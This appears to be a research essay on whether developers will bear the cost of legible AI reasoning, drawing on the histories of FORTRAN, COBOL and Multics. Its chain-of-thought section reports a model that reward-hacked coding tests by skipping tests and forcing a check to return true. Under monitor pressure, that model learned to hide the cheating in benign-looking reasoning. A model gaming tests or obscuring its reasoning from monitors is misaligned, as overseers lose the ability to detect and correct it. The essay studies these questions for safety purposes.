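# Will competitive pressure tolerate the performance cost of legible AI systems? Evidence from the history of assembler and compilers

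## The question and the two kinds of cost

An AI system is legible if a person, or a tool that person trusts, can read its workings well enough to tell what it is doing and why. The leading AI models are partly legible because they work through hard problems in written text before they answer. Other designs do more of that work in internal numbers, which people cannot yet read nearly as well, and they may turn out to be cheaper or more capable. Companies that sell AI models compete on both price and capability. The question is whether rival developers will keep a legible system if it costs more to run than an equally capable illegible one.

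In 2026 this became a practical worry. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. In September, Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) reported fears that OpenAI's Astra model was a step towards opaque reasoning. It also reported the chief scientist's assurance that the company would keep the model's reasoning interpretable.

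Programmers have faced a comparable choice since the 1950s. They could write machine instructions by hand and get a fast program that few people could follow, or write in a more readable language and accept any speed lost in compiling it.

### One line of arithmetic, written twice

A computer's processor carries out machine instructions. Each is a number that stands for one small step, such as fetching a value from memory or adding two values together. Assembler is a notation that gives those instructions names, almost one for one (the word also covers the program that turns the names back into numbers). A high-level language leaves the machine out of the notation altogether. Here is a line of FORTRAN, the language that IBM developed in the 1950s for its 704 computer:

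```
D = A + B * C
```

And here is the same calculation in assembler for the 704:

```
LDQ B     fetch B into the multiplying register
FMP C     multiply it by C
FAD A     add A to the product
STO D     store the sum as D
```

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the FORTRAN, but checking the assembler requires knowing where the machine keeps a number between steps. A compiler is a program that translates the high-level line into machine instructions, which programmers call the object program. The processor runs these instructions, and people mostly don't read them.

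The translation can waste running time. Suppose the next line of the program is `E = D + F`. A simple compiler, which handles each line separately, fetches D again, adds F and stores E, so the two lines take seven instructions. A programmer writing the instructions by hand would skip the fetch, because the adding register still holds D, and would also skip storing D if no later line needs it. That leaves five instructions. The abstraction cost is the running time or memory lost when a programmer uses a high-level language instead of writing machine instructions by hand. It depends on the compiler as much as on the language, since a better compiler makes the same two savings. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team, made object programs nearly as fast as hand-written ones a central goal.

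In return, the programmer had far less to write. According to Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, a program of 1,000 assembly instructions might shrink to about 50 FORTRAN statements. Many working programmers still objected, most often about efficiency. Haldar also describes a complaint about control. Programmers who had not specified every step did not see how to trust the result. They had a point, because an assembler listing shows exactly what the machine will do. But it shows very little of what the program is for, and FORTRAN code does roughly the reverse. Whether code is "readable" therefore depends on which of the two the reader wants to know.

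### Why a model writes its reasoning down

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To choose the next token, the model passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, so each pass allows only a limited number of sequential computation steps. The model then adds the chosen token to its input and runs through the layers again. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this process to a person using a scratchpad to do a hard sum. The model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back for the next step. A reasoning model is trained to do this at length before it answers, and the text it writes during this process is its chain of thought.

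*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that this text should reveal some of a model's reasoning because of the design of the transformer, which nearly all the leading models used at the time. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers, and only the written tokens can carry it from a late layer back to an early one. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

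This shows that the information is in the text, but not that a person could understand it. For that, Korbak and colleagues point to training. Models learn first from human writing, so they tend to use words in their chains of thought much as people do. But further training that rewards only correct answers might pull the text away from ordinary English, and a new architecture might let a model take more steps without writing. Many tasks also don't require a model to write down its reasoning, even though it tends to. A monitor can use this tendency while it lasts, but it is less reliable than if the model had to write its reasoning down to complete the task.

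The monitor is an automated system, now commonly another language model, that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes a trial of one at OpenAI during the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it found two ways to cheat that worked almost everywhere. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that caused the tests to be skipped. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. It caught 60 per cent of these cheats when it could see only the model's actions and outputs. When it could also read the chain of thought, it caught 95 per cent, at nearly the same precision (77 per cent against 81). The model often wrote openly about its cheating.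 In one case it noted that a genuine solution would be hard, wrote that it could "fudge" the matter, and made a checking function always return "true".

### Legible text that hides the cheating

An experiment in the same paper shows that a chain of thought can be legible without being monitorable. Baker and colleagues trained another model on similar coding tasks and rewarded it only if it passed the tests and its chain of thought did not trigger the monitor. The model cheated less than before, though still at a significant rate, and the share of cheats that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. The chain of thought was still in plain English. In a typical example, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the problem and which files to look at, then rewrote a test to make it pass.

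By their definitions, a chain of thought is faithful with respect to some important property of a model's behaviour, such as whether its code cheats, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. It is legible to a particular monitor if that monitor can understand it. A chain of thought in French, for example, is illegible to a monitor that reads only English. Monitoring needs both. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the text was faithful and the first monitor could not read it. If every monitor fails, nobody can be sure whether the text was unfaithful or illegible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds a more mundane failure, in which the text states the relevant fact clearly and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion.

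Legibility is how far a person or a trusted tool can read what a system is doing and why. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of the system's behaviour, especially misconduct, from its reasoning, actions and outputs. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, defines it similarly broadly, so a system with a poor chain of thought could still be monitorable if its actions revealed what it was doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures what a human could follow and treats the result as a lower bound, since an AI monitor may be able to read more.

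Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening in the newest models, some faster than the team expected.

### Compute, ability and delay

Keeping a system monitorable can mean turning down improvements. Early in training, the model that OpenAI's researchers penalised for suspicious thoughts solved more problems honestly than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. A developer who refuses to train that way, because the chain of thought may later conceal cheating, gives up that gain. A developer can also save money by shortening the chain of thought, or by using a design that computes more for each token, but either change may leave the monitor less to read. Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the slightly less capable models or more expensive inference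 (running a trained model) that a developer accepts to keep a system monitorable.

The name descends from "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system do what people intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, compute and lost performance under that heading, and warns that the word "tax" can mislead people into thinking only of money. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* offers a way to put lost performance and compute on one scale. Suppose the safer model scores lower on some task, and needs T per cent more compute at inference to climb back to the old score. Then the tax is T per cent. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. (The essay also prices writing four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40 per cent. By the same counting it should be 30, because the developer would have paid for one of the four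 anyway.)

Converting a lost score into the extra compute needed to restore it is useful, but it only works when more compute can restore the score. If no amount of compute can, the system has lost ability, and that loss can't be expressed as machine time.

Delay should be counted separately. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date, and imagines a race in which control goes to whoever finishes first. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses that race if it takes 100 days longer. One of these costs can also rise while another falls. FORTRAN used more machine time but saved programmers' time, so a firm that accepted slower object programs might well have had its results sooner. A single "cost of legibility" would hide the time saved, which may have been the main reason for accepting slower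 programs.

### When a developer pays willingly

Legibility has a cost *c* and a private benefit *p* to the developer, and a shared benefit *s* to everyone else. The developer will adopt it willingly when *p* is greater than *c*. It is worth having, for everyone taken together, when *p* + *s* is greater than *c*. When *c* is greater than *p* but less than *p* + *s*, legibility is worth having overall, but the developer won't adopt it willingly.

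An example with invented numbers shows the effect of competition there. Five developers each decide whether to keep their models readable. A developer that does so loses 10 and gains 4 from catching faults early. Each of the other four also gains 3, since a disaster at one company would bring distrust on all of them. If all five keep their models readable, each comes out 6 ahead (4, plus 12 from the others, minus 10). If one drops legibility while the rest keep it, that one gets 12. Dropping it leaves a developer 6 better off whatever the others do, so all five drop it and end with nothing. Each would have preferred that all five kept their models readable, even without counting any benefit to the public.

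Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI developers face this kind of coordination problem. They write that everyone might benefit from monitorable designs, but individual companies might still abandon them for fear of being outcompeted, particularly if models that do not reason in human language perform about as well and cost less.

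The cost in the rule also depends on what rivals do. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model over the internet can easily switch supplier. But if every supplier bears the same tax, customers have no cheaper supplier to switch to, and the only loss is the 10 per cent itself. The essay adds that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research, since those need not win customers.

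Legibility certainly has some private benefit for AI developers. OpenAI's monitor detected the test-skipping trick before the human researchers did, and they could then repair the training environment, which helps the company even if no one outside hears of it. The benefits of alignment in general can sometimes outweigh the drawbacks. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Readable reasoning may be less commercially attractive, though, because much of the harm that monitoring prevents would fall on people outside the company.

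*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that commercial as well as technical pressures could end the view into models' reasoning that chains of thought now provide. It suggests that developers might forgo a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Most developers could probably agree to that trade. But the Forum gives no figure for how large a gain they should refuse, and a large gain would tempt competitors most.

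We can't yet observe how that temptation plays out over decades in AI, but we can in programming. For seventy years, competing organisations have chosen between faster code written by hand and slower code that more people could read, with their own money at stake. They gave up hand-tuned assembler in most places and kept it in a few, so we can compare decisions of both kinds, often with the cost on record. When a company chose readable code and kept most of the benefit, because its own staff could write and repair programs more cheaply, its choice shows how firms behave when *p* is large. We can learn more about AI from the cases in which most of the benefit went to somebody else.

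## FORTRAN on the IBM 704, 1953 to 1958

In 1953 a programmer who found assembler too laborious could already use an easier "automatic programming" system, if the computer centre would pay for the machine time. Backus (1981) reports in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that these systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Most of them let the programmer write for an imaginary machine with more convenient instructions than the real one had. A program on the real machine then decoded each imaginary instruction and carried it out. Backus had written one of these systems himself, Speedcoding for the IBM 701.

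Much of the lost time went on floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number is a string of digits with a scale attached, as in 6.02 × 10²³, so a scientist doesn't need to know in advance how large a result will be. The 701 had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. Programmers could use plain numbers and track the scale by hand, which made programs fast but miserable to write, or they could call a subroutine of many instructions for every floating-point operation. The automatic systems called these subroutines constantly. They also counted loops and worked out addresses inefficiently, but the subroutines took so long that this inefficiency added relatively little to the running time.

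IBM announced the 704 in about May 1954. Its circuits did floating-point arithmetic directly, about ten times faster than subroutines on older machines. It also had index registers, small stores whose contents the machine combines with the address in an instruction, so that one instruction can work through a whole list. These features removed the main reason for using the older automatic systems and exposed their inefficiencies, which Backus wrote had "nowhere to hide" on the 704. As an invented example, a hand-written program on an older machine might spend 90 seconds in floating-point subroutines and 10 on loops and addresses. An automatic system that takes three times as long over the loops and addresses would need 120 seconds, only a fifth more. With the arithmetic ten times faster, the hand-written program would take 19 seconds and the automatic one 39, about twice as long.

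### What a computer centre stood to save

In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus (1976) attributed FORTRAN to the economics of programming, not to "some brainstorm about the beauty of programming in mathematical notation". Writing and debugging programs already cost more than running them, and he expected the gap to widen as computers got cheaper. He put this to his manager at IBM, Cuthbert Hurd, in about December 1953, and Hurd agreed without an argument.

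The programmers at a typical centre cost at least as much as its computer, and between a quarter and a half of the computer's time went on debugging. If a centre split its budget evenly between programmers and computer, and half the computer's time went on debugging, then programming and debugging took 75% of the budget and left 25% for runs that produced results. Other estimates from the team were no higher. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) put problem preparation at about two-thirds of the cost of solving most scientific problems, and *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gave a range of a half to three-quarters.

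The team expected FORTRAN to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been. On the budget of 100, that would reduce the 75 to 15. The other 25 would grow in proportion to running time, so if compiled programs take *k* times as long to run as hand-written ones, the new total is 15 + 25*k*. The centre would spend 40 if compiled programs ran as fast as hand-written ones, and 65 if they ran at half the speed. The saving would disappear only when *k* reached 3.4.

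The answer depends heavily on how much of the budget went to programming before FORTRAN. The table repeats the calculation for four shares, assuming that FORTRAN cuts the programming part to a fifth.

| Programming and debugging, out of 100 | Total cost if programs run at half speed | Slowdown at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 110 | 1.8 |
| 67 | 80 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 65 | 3.4 |
| 90 | 38 | 8.2 |

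This arithmetic is only illustrative. It omits the machine time spent on compiling and assumes that debugging runs do not slow down with everything else. If they slow down too, break-even for the centre that spends 75 on programming falls from 3.4 to 3. Still, the arithmetic suggests why people had used systems as slow as Speedcoding. For a job run only once or twice, programming was nearly all of the cost, so a fivefold slowdown could still leave the customer better off.

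The last row also gives a rough idea of delay. Backus, Beeber and colleagues estimated that planning, writing and debugging took more than 90 per cent of the time from starting on a problem to getting the answer. If all of that work had shrunk to a fifth, a 100-day job would have taken 38 days, even if the program ran at half speed. Planning would not have shrunk that much, so the real gain would have been smaller.

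### Why half speed looked dangerous

On these figures, many centres would have gained from a compiler even if it halved the speed of their programs. But Backus and his team believed that FORTRAN's acceptance would be "in serious danger" if, in its first months, it turned a reasonable scientific program into an object program only half as fast as the hand-coded version.

Part of the explanation is in the table's first row, where a centre that spent half its money on running programs would have lost money by the change. Backus said in a 1978 conference talk (*Transcript of Presentation*) that the 704's principal customers were aerospace companies with very large calculations. Programming is a small share of the cost of a calculation that runs for hours, week after week, so these customers could have lost money even if the average centre saved.

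The sum also assumes that a centre can always buy more machine time. George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors Research Laboratories, said in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that the 704 there broke down often enough to limit how large a program it could run, because it "just didn't hold out that long". A program that takes twice as long on such a machine may never finish.

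Automatic programming also had a bad reputation. Backus wrote of "purveyors of snake oil" who credited their systems with an almost human understanding of what the user wanted. Customers who looked closer found slow systems that did clerical tasks and were full of exceptions. In late 1954 and early 1955, he and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704, and promised them object programs about as fast as hand-written ones. Most of the listeners had heard such promises before and did not believe them. An average saving in the budget would probably not have won them over if the first test programs had run at half speed. Backus and Heising, in *FORTRAN* (1964), recalled the fear that unfavourable comparisons would lead people to reject the system.

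Even the centres that liked the idea of FORTRAN could not check in advance how efficient it would be. Ryckman's group at General Motors saw at once that engineers would find it easier to learn, read and change, but the computer time it would need was "the big unknown" until the compiler arrived.

### Programmers who would not switch

Programmers were best placed to judge an object program, and their standing rested on writing such programs by hand. Backus called them a "priesthood". He wrote that they welcomed small aids that took away drudgery but treated any plan to open programming to outsiders with hostility and derision. His main example was a compiler for algebraic formulas that J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. Backus thought it elegant but found hardly a mention of it in the literature of the next few years. The priesthood's hostility may not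 be the only reason. The compiler slowed programs about tenfold, and it ran on Whirlwind, of which there was only one. Speedcoding, which Backus considered the clumsier design, ran on the 701 and spread to many of the eighteen installations that had one.

Hamming (1997) gave a fuller account of the resistance in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*. Hamming, a mathematician who rented time on IBM's machine, had once spent a full year with a programmer from Bell Telephone Laboratories coding one big problem in raw binary. For the next problem, he asked her to try an early IBM assembler, which let her write names instead of binary addresses, and she found it much easier. They described it to about a hundred people who ate in the same IBM cafeteria, and as far as he knew, only one showed any interest.

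A better assembler, called SAP, followed some years later. Hamming guessed that about 1 per cent of the older programmers took an interest in it. Others called it "sissy stuff" and said that a real programmer would not waste machine capacity on assembling. When pressed, they admitted that finding and fixing errors by the old methods used more machine time than SAP did. They also complained that they could no longer tell where anything was in storage. When the centre supplied maps, they pored over them and went on correcting errors in binary.

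Hamming recalled that people first said nobody could build FORTRAN, then that it would waste too much machine time and capacity, and finally that no respectable programmer would use it even if it worked. A fast compiler could answer the first two objections but not the third. Hamming told his programmer to write the next problem in FORTRAN, remove the errors, and let him test whether it solved the right problem. She could then rewrite the inner loop in machine language if she wished, as some programmers still do. He estimated that the two of them produced almost ten times as much as the others for about the same effort.

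Hamming was writing about forty years later, and his numbers are guesses. Such memories can be wrong. For years Backus told people that FORTRAN took its algebraic notation from a demonstration of Laning and Zierler's compiler, until one of his own letters from 1954 showed that his team was already planning the notation before they saw it. The witnesses do agree about the resistance, though. Grace Hopper, whose group built some of the earliest compilers, recalled that the computing establishment of those years insisted that any program that had to run efficiently be written in octal, a base-eight shorthand for the machine's binary.

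### How the compiler matched hand-written code

Backus's team treated the language as the easy part and made it up as they went along. The hard part was the object program. This FORTRAN fragment adds up the third row of a table called A, which has 20 rows and 20 columns:

```
      SUM = 0.0
      DO 5 J = 1, 20
    5 SUM = SUM + A(3,J)
```

The DO statement repeats everything down to statement 5, with J equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 20. The machine's memory is a single sequence of numbered cells, and FORTRAN stores a table in it one column after another. A(I,J) is therefore (I − 1) + 20 × (J − 1) cells from the start of the table, which is 2 + 80 = 82 cells for A(3,5) and 102 for A(3,6).

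A simple compiler would compute that formula on each pass through the loop, which would take 20 multiplications. Someone writing by hand would see that each entry is 20 cells after the last and would just add 20 to the address. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller, who wrote this part of the compiler, had to make it generate the same additions. These are safe only if the subscripts change by a constant amount on each pass, which can be hard to prove. Backus and Heising give the example of a loop containing the statement J = J + F(K). To save a few multiplications there, a compiler would need to check that either K stays constant throughout the loop, or K changes by constant steps and F is a linear function.

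The team decided that the compiler would find an address by addition only when a DO statement controlled the subscript, and would otherwise calculate it from scratch. A programmer who knew this rule could tell from the source which loops would run fast. The demand for speed also limited what people could write in the readable language. The team allowed a table no more than three subscripts, because the number of cases to analyse grew exponentially with the number of subscripts.

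Nelson and Ziller's section also moved work out of loops. When a loop that repeats 20 times sits inside another that repeats 20 times, an instruction in the inner loop runs 400 times, while one placed before both loops runs once. For example, if the upper limit of an inner loop is a variable N, the object program has to convert N into a number that its loop test can use. The compiler searched for the outermost loop within which N did not change, and put the calculation there. It could also recognise a pair of loops that together visited every cell of a table in order, and replace them with a single loop.

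The team then had to deal with the 704's index registers. A calculation on several tables might need a dozen running addresses at once, but the machine had only three registers to hold them. Nelson and Ziller had planned to choose the registers as they generated the instructions, but found they couldn't do it well. Backus suggested generating instructions for an imaginary 704 with as many index registers as they liked, and letting later sections of the compiler fit the result to the real machine.

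To fit it well, the compiler had to know which parts of a program would run most. Lois Haibt wrote the section of the compiler that estimated this. It divided the program into blocks, each a stretch of instructions with one way in and one way out, and then simulated a run, drawing a random number at each branch to choose the path. A programmer who knew that one branch was nine times as likely as another could say so in a FREQUENCY statement, and the compiler weighted the draw accordingly. It counted how often the simulation passed from each block to the next to estimate where the real program would spend its time.

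Sheldon Best, on loan from MIT, wrote the section that assigned the three real registers. It started with the most heavily used link between blocks of the program and worked outwards to the rarer ones. When an instruction needed an index value that was not in a register, the compiler looked ahead and replaced the value whose next use was furthest away. If the registers held values for tables A, B and C, and the program needed the value for D now and then those for B, A and C in that order, the compiler would replace C's value. For code without branches, Best's rule was the same as one that Belady proved optimal in 1965. Because the compiler assigned registers to the busy parts of the program first, most of the extra loading and storing fell in parts that seldom ran.

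### Where the cost went

The work took two and a half years and 18 person-years. Backus had told customers to expect the compiler in about six months, and the estimate stayed at six months for the next two years. By the team's rough count, the finished compiler had 24,000 instructions, 14,000 of them in the sections that handled indexing, loop analysis and registers. Backus, Beeber and colleagues wrote that most of its complexity came from the effort to compete with hand-written programs.

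A compiler that did not try to optimise its object programs took far less work to build. Alan Perlis and his colleagues wrote one, called IT, for the IBM 650, a smaller machine, and had it running about a year after they started. Backus recalled with some annoyance that Perlis used to give talks asking why the FORTRAN team had needed 25 person-years when one of his graduate students had written an IT compiler in a summer.

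Customers did give up some machine time to compiling. The 704 needed about a minute to translate the one-word program STOP, and after that it produced about 100 instructions a minute. Backus and Heising describe an early program that took 20 minutes to compile. Ten of those minutes went to grouping its blocks for assigning index registers, although the program used none. For a small program that would run only once, compiling could be a large part of the total machine time. At General Motors, a program of more than 300 or 400 statements generally cost too much to keep recompiling, until FORTRAN II let programmers compile a large job in pieces in 1958.

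IBM moved most of the overhead of abstraction out of running programs, where it would have slowed every customer's every run, and into a single large development effort and the machine time needed for each compilation. IBM could justify that effort because it had many customers, whereas no single computer centre would have found it worth doing alone. Spread over the 66 machines that had FORTRAN by the autumn of 1958, the 18 person-years of development come to a little over three months' work for each.

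### Results and adoption

Backus, Beeber and colleagues described one job in detail, but conceded that a single case chosen by a system's builders is seldom a good measure of the system. A programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual, and wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The 704 compiled it in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, but he found the mistake by studying the output, rewrote one statement, recompiled, and got the right answer. He estimated that coding by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and that the hand-coded program would not have run appreciably faster.

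Customers' figures from the next year or so are better evidence. The Service Bureau Corporation, which did a lot of contract programming, kept careful records of programmers' time and of machine time spent on debugging. Backus reported in his 1958 paper that the company found a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembler. A job came to about the same number of instructions either way, so the whole job also cost about a quarter as much. At General Motors, according to Ryckman, FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding by a factor of between five and ten, and the total cost of programming, including computer time for compiling and debugging, by a factor of two and a half. He added that the comparison soon became less meaningful because people began to write larger and more complicated programs.

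These savings fell short of the fivefold cut that the team had hoped for. A centre that spent 75 per cent of its budget on programming would break even at a 3.25-fold slowdown with the Service Bureau's fourfold saving, and at a 2.8-fold slowdown with the General Motors saving.

The evidence on running speed is thinner. Backus wrote in 1958 that users had found FORTRAN programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones, but he gave no timings of the same job done both ways. In 1976 he claimed that FORTRAN programs often outperformed hand-coded ones. Backus and Heising were more careful, saying that a user who formed loops with DO statements and did not write wasteful source code usually got a program that compared well with hand-coded ones. All of this evidence comes from the people who built the compiler. Their customers had good reason to check, however, and Backus and Heising say the customers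 came to rely on the system only after inspecting the object programs and finding them acceptable.

IBM sent FORTRAN to every 704 installation in April 1957. By the end of that year it accounted for 40 per cent of the computer's load at General Motors Research. Much of this was work that programmers had converted from assembler, and still more came from groups outside the programming staff. A survey of 26 installations in April 1958 found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems, and many used it for 80 per cent or more. By that autumn about 60 installations had FORTRAN, and usage reports indicated that it was producing more than half of the machine instructions written for their 66 machines. *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* records that when Backus was asked at the 1978 conference why such a sceptical audience had adopted FORTRAN so quickly, he replied,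 "Mainly it was economics."

A computing centre paid its programmers and rented its computer out of one budget, so it kept any savings on programming and bore any loss on computing. Almost all the benefit of FORTRAN was therefore private, in the sense used earlier. Customers took up FORTRAN quickly, but its object programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones, so they never had to decide whether to accept programs at half speed in exchange for easier programming. This limits what the episode can show about tolerance for slower systems. In 1981 Backus still believed that languages like FORTRAN would have spread much later without efficient object programs.

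### Object code that its authors took for errors

In the late summer of 1956 the team began to get pieces of compiled code from the machine, and the code astonished them. It often differed so much from the source that they assumed the compiler had made a mistake, until they studied the code and saw that it was right. Some jumps corresponded to no control statement in the source. A DO statement might produce no instructions in one program, while the identical statement in another produced several groups of them in different places. The programmers who had written a section of the compiler could usually explain its effects. Peter Sheridan, for example, could show why the code for an expression looked nothing like the original formula.

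The team's pursuit of speed made the object code very hard to follow. When a compiler translates each line separately, a patient reader can match the object program to its source line by line. In the earlier two-line example, the shorter version never stores D, although the source has a line that sets it. Every improvement of this kind made the object program match the source less closely. As a result, few people could read the object code of an efficient FORTRAN program, even though an engineer could read its source.

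At first people read the object programs. Ryckman remembered that at General Motors it was "great sport" to scan them and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity. IBM also gave each installation a complete listing of the compiler, a volume four or five inches thick. But programmers did not need the object code to find out why a program gave wrong answers. Backus, Beeber and colleagues advised adding PRINT statements to the source, comparing the printed values with hand-calculated ones, and correcting the source. The compiler also caught many mistakes during translation.

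IBM was responsible for fixing faults in the compiler. Customers reported them by telegram, letter and telephone until the late summer of 1957. The programmer responsible for the faulty section traced each fault, and IBM sent correction cards to every installation.

It also helped that hand-written programs were already hard to read. Each programmer in the early 1950s had private tricks for saving time and storage, and Backus recalled that programmers could not adapt each other's programs to new problems because they could not read them. A centre that moved to FORTRAN gained a source program that its staff could read, although they still could not follow the machine code.

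## Business and operating-system software, 1960 to 1975

FORTRAN's first customers got readable source programs with little loss of speed, but firms that adopted COBOL a few years later gave up more efficiency. Computer manufacturers and the US Department of Defense, the world's largest computer user, began planning COBOL in 1959 as a common language for business programs. Its statements read like stiff English, such as `ADD OVERTIME TO PAY`. Early COBOL compilers often took one or two hours to translate a single program, and commonly produced five times as much machine code as a programmer would have written in assembler.

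Honeywell claimed in *COBOL Orientation for Management* (1965) that its average COBOL program was by then 85 to 90 per cent as efficient as one in assembler. The document is a 14-page sales brochure for the COBOL compilers on Honeywell's Series 200 computers, though Haldar cites it as a "management briefing". Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembler programmer could do better, but asked how many such people were "available or even needed" at the average installation.

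If efficiency here means running time, the compiled programs took 11 to 18 per cent longer. A firm that split its budget evenly between running programs and writing them would then have needed to cut its programming costs by at most 18 per cent to break even. Boutell (1966), in *Problem-Oriented Languages*, put the saving in programming effort at up to 80 per cent, but acknowledged that less efficient machine code offset some of it. Honeywell was selling computers and did not explain how it had measured efficiency. Its concession about skilled programmers is more credible, because it did not help sales.

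Honeywell also appealed to managers' worries about staff leaving, asking whether a new programmer could take over in the middle of a job or would have to start again because he could not interpret the existing work. One customer reported that people with any COBOL experience were productive on its new system after less than eight hours of orientation.

Faster compiling also helped keep the source program accurate. When a translation took an hour or more, programmers had good reason to patch the machine code directly, after which the source no longer matched the running program. Honeywell's compiler could translate an average program in under two minutes, so programmers could make even minor changes in the source.

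### Operating systems stayed in assembler

An operating system shares out a computer's memory, processor time and devices among the other programs. Its core, the supervisor, serves every user, so slow or bulky code in it affects them all. In the early 1960s programmers wrote almost all operating systems in assembler because they thought compiled code was too inefficient, according to Multicians, a website of recollections by people who built the Multics operating system.

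MIT's CTSS, an early system that let many people use one computer at once, was typical. Its programmers wrote nearly the whole supervisor in assembler. The exception was the scheduler, which decides whose program runs next. They wrote it in a high-level language so that they could experiment with it safely. Fernando Corbató, who led the work, recalled in a talk printed in *Proceedings of PL1 Seminars* (1968) that the compiler had been very effective where they used it. But compiled code took up somewhat more memory, and the supervisor had too little to hold much of it.

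Burroughs broke with this practice. It designed its B 5000 computer and the operating system together, and *Operating System for the B 5000* (Oliphint, 1964) lists as a main objective that customers should do all their programming in COBOL and ALGOL, a high-level language for scientific work. According to the Computer History Museum's notes on a brochure from Burroughs (1964), the company also wrote the operating system in ALGOL. Oliphint reported great advantages in documentation and debugging. But Burroughs had built the hardware to suit such languages, so its customers may have lost little speed by using them. Their choice is therefore weak evidence of how much speed they would have given up.

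IBM wrote OS/360, the operating system for its main line of computers, in assembler. It also adapted OS/360 into a real-time system for the Apollo 11 mission. According to a memo by Bemer, 50 programmers built the real-time system, mostly in assembler, and 250 wrote the applications to run on it, mostly in FORTRAN, a more readable language.

Most of the industry agreed with IBM. Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen observed in *Multics* (1972) that most builders of operating systems had chosen machine language because the economics of a high-level language were uncertain. As late as 1975, Markstein wrote in *Operating System Specification* that designers of systems software did not generally use high-level languages. By then businesses had been buying compilers for their own applications for more than a decade.

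### What Multics paid

MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric began Multics in 1964 to provide a computing service that would run continuously, like an electric utility. They wrote it in PL/I, a large new language that IBM was promoting. Corbató's *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming* (1969) estimates that the compiled code was about two times worse than hand-written code, without separating speed from size. This was mainly because the compiler could not optimise well. For example, it recalculated a complicated address each time the program used it.

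A good programmer's first attempt was 5 to 10 times worse than hand-written code. Corbató attributed this mainly to programmers not realising how much machinery a statement would trigger. One of them declared a table of 37-bit entries on a machine with 36-bit words, so each entry started at a different place within a word and the program needed many extra instructions to extract it. The team eventually made the compiler print "IDIOTIC" beside such code.

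A PL/I program was easier to understand than one in assembler, but it didn't show how much time and space each line would take. Corbató wanted the compiler to give the programmer an estimate of both for every statement. Honeywell offered its COBOL customers something similar, a list of how many machine instructions each form of each verb produced.

Corbató thought the loss bearable because a supervisor uses only 10 per cent of a computer's time in a well-made system, and perhaps 50 per cent at the extreme. If a hand-written supervisor takes 10 minutes for every 90 minutes of users' work, running it at half speed raises the total from 100 minutes to 110. With an even split between supervisor and users, the total rises to 150. Corbató warned that a factor of 5 or 10 in the wrong places "can sink the system", and a tenfold slowdown of the whole supervisor would raise the two totals to 190 and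 550 minutes.

The choice of PL/I also caused delay. No working compiler existed when the project chose the language. An outside firm promised one in 12 to 18 months, but after 24 months the team stopped expecting anything useful. Meanwhile, two Bell Laboratories researchers, Doug McIlroy and Robert Morris, had offered to make a temporary compiler in about six months. They and their helpers took more than 15 months to produce a barely usable one. Corbató said that if he were asked to do it all again, he would probably choose FORTRAN to meet a firm deadline, and PL/I or its equivalent for "a problem with a future".

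### Redesigning instead of recoding

The Multics team could have regained speed by rewriting slow parts in assembler. Corbató called this a last resort, like parachuting out of an aeroplane, because a part rewritten in assembler would be hard to change again. The team mostly changed the design instead. One programmer reworked the program that managed the high-speed drum, a storage device that held whatever did not fit in memory. He cut it from 50,000 words to 10,000 in less than a month, though he had not finished checking it. Two others spent nearly two months on the program that controlled input and output. They dropped perhaps a tenth of its features and cut it from 65,000 words to 30,000, and it then ran five or ten times faster in critical places.

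If compiled code was also twice as large as hand code, the original design of that second program would have taken about 32,500 words in assembler. The redesigned PL/I version was slightly smaller. On that assumption, redesigning the readable program saved at least as much space as hand-coding the original design would have. Corbató credited the high-level language with making such redesigns possible, though he thought that almost any compiler might have done as well. Nobody tried the same redesigns in assembler for comparison.

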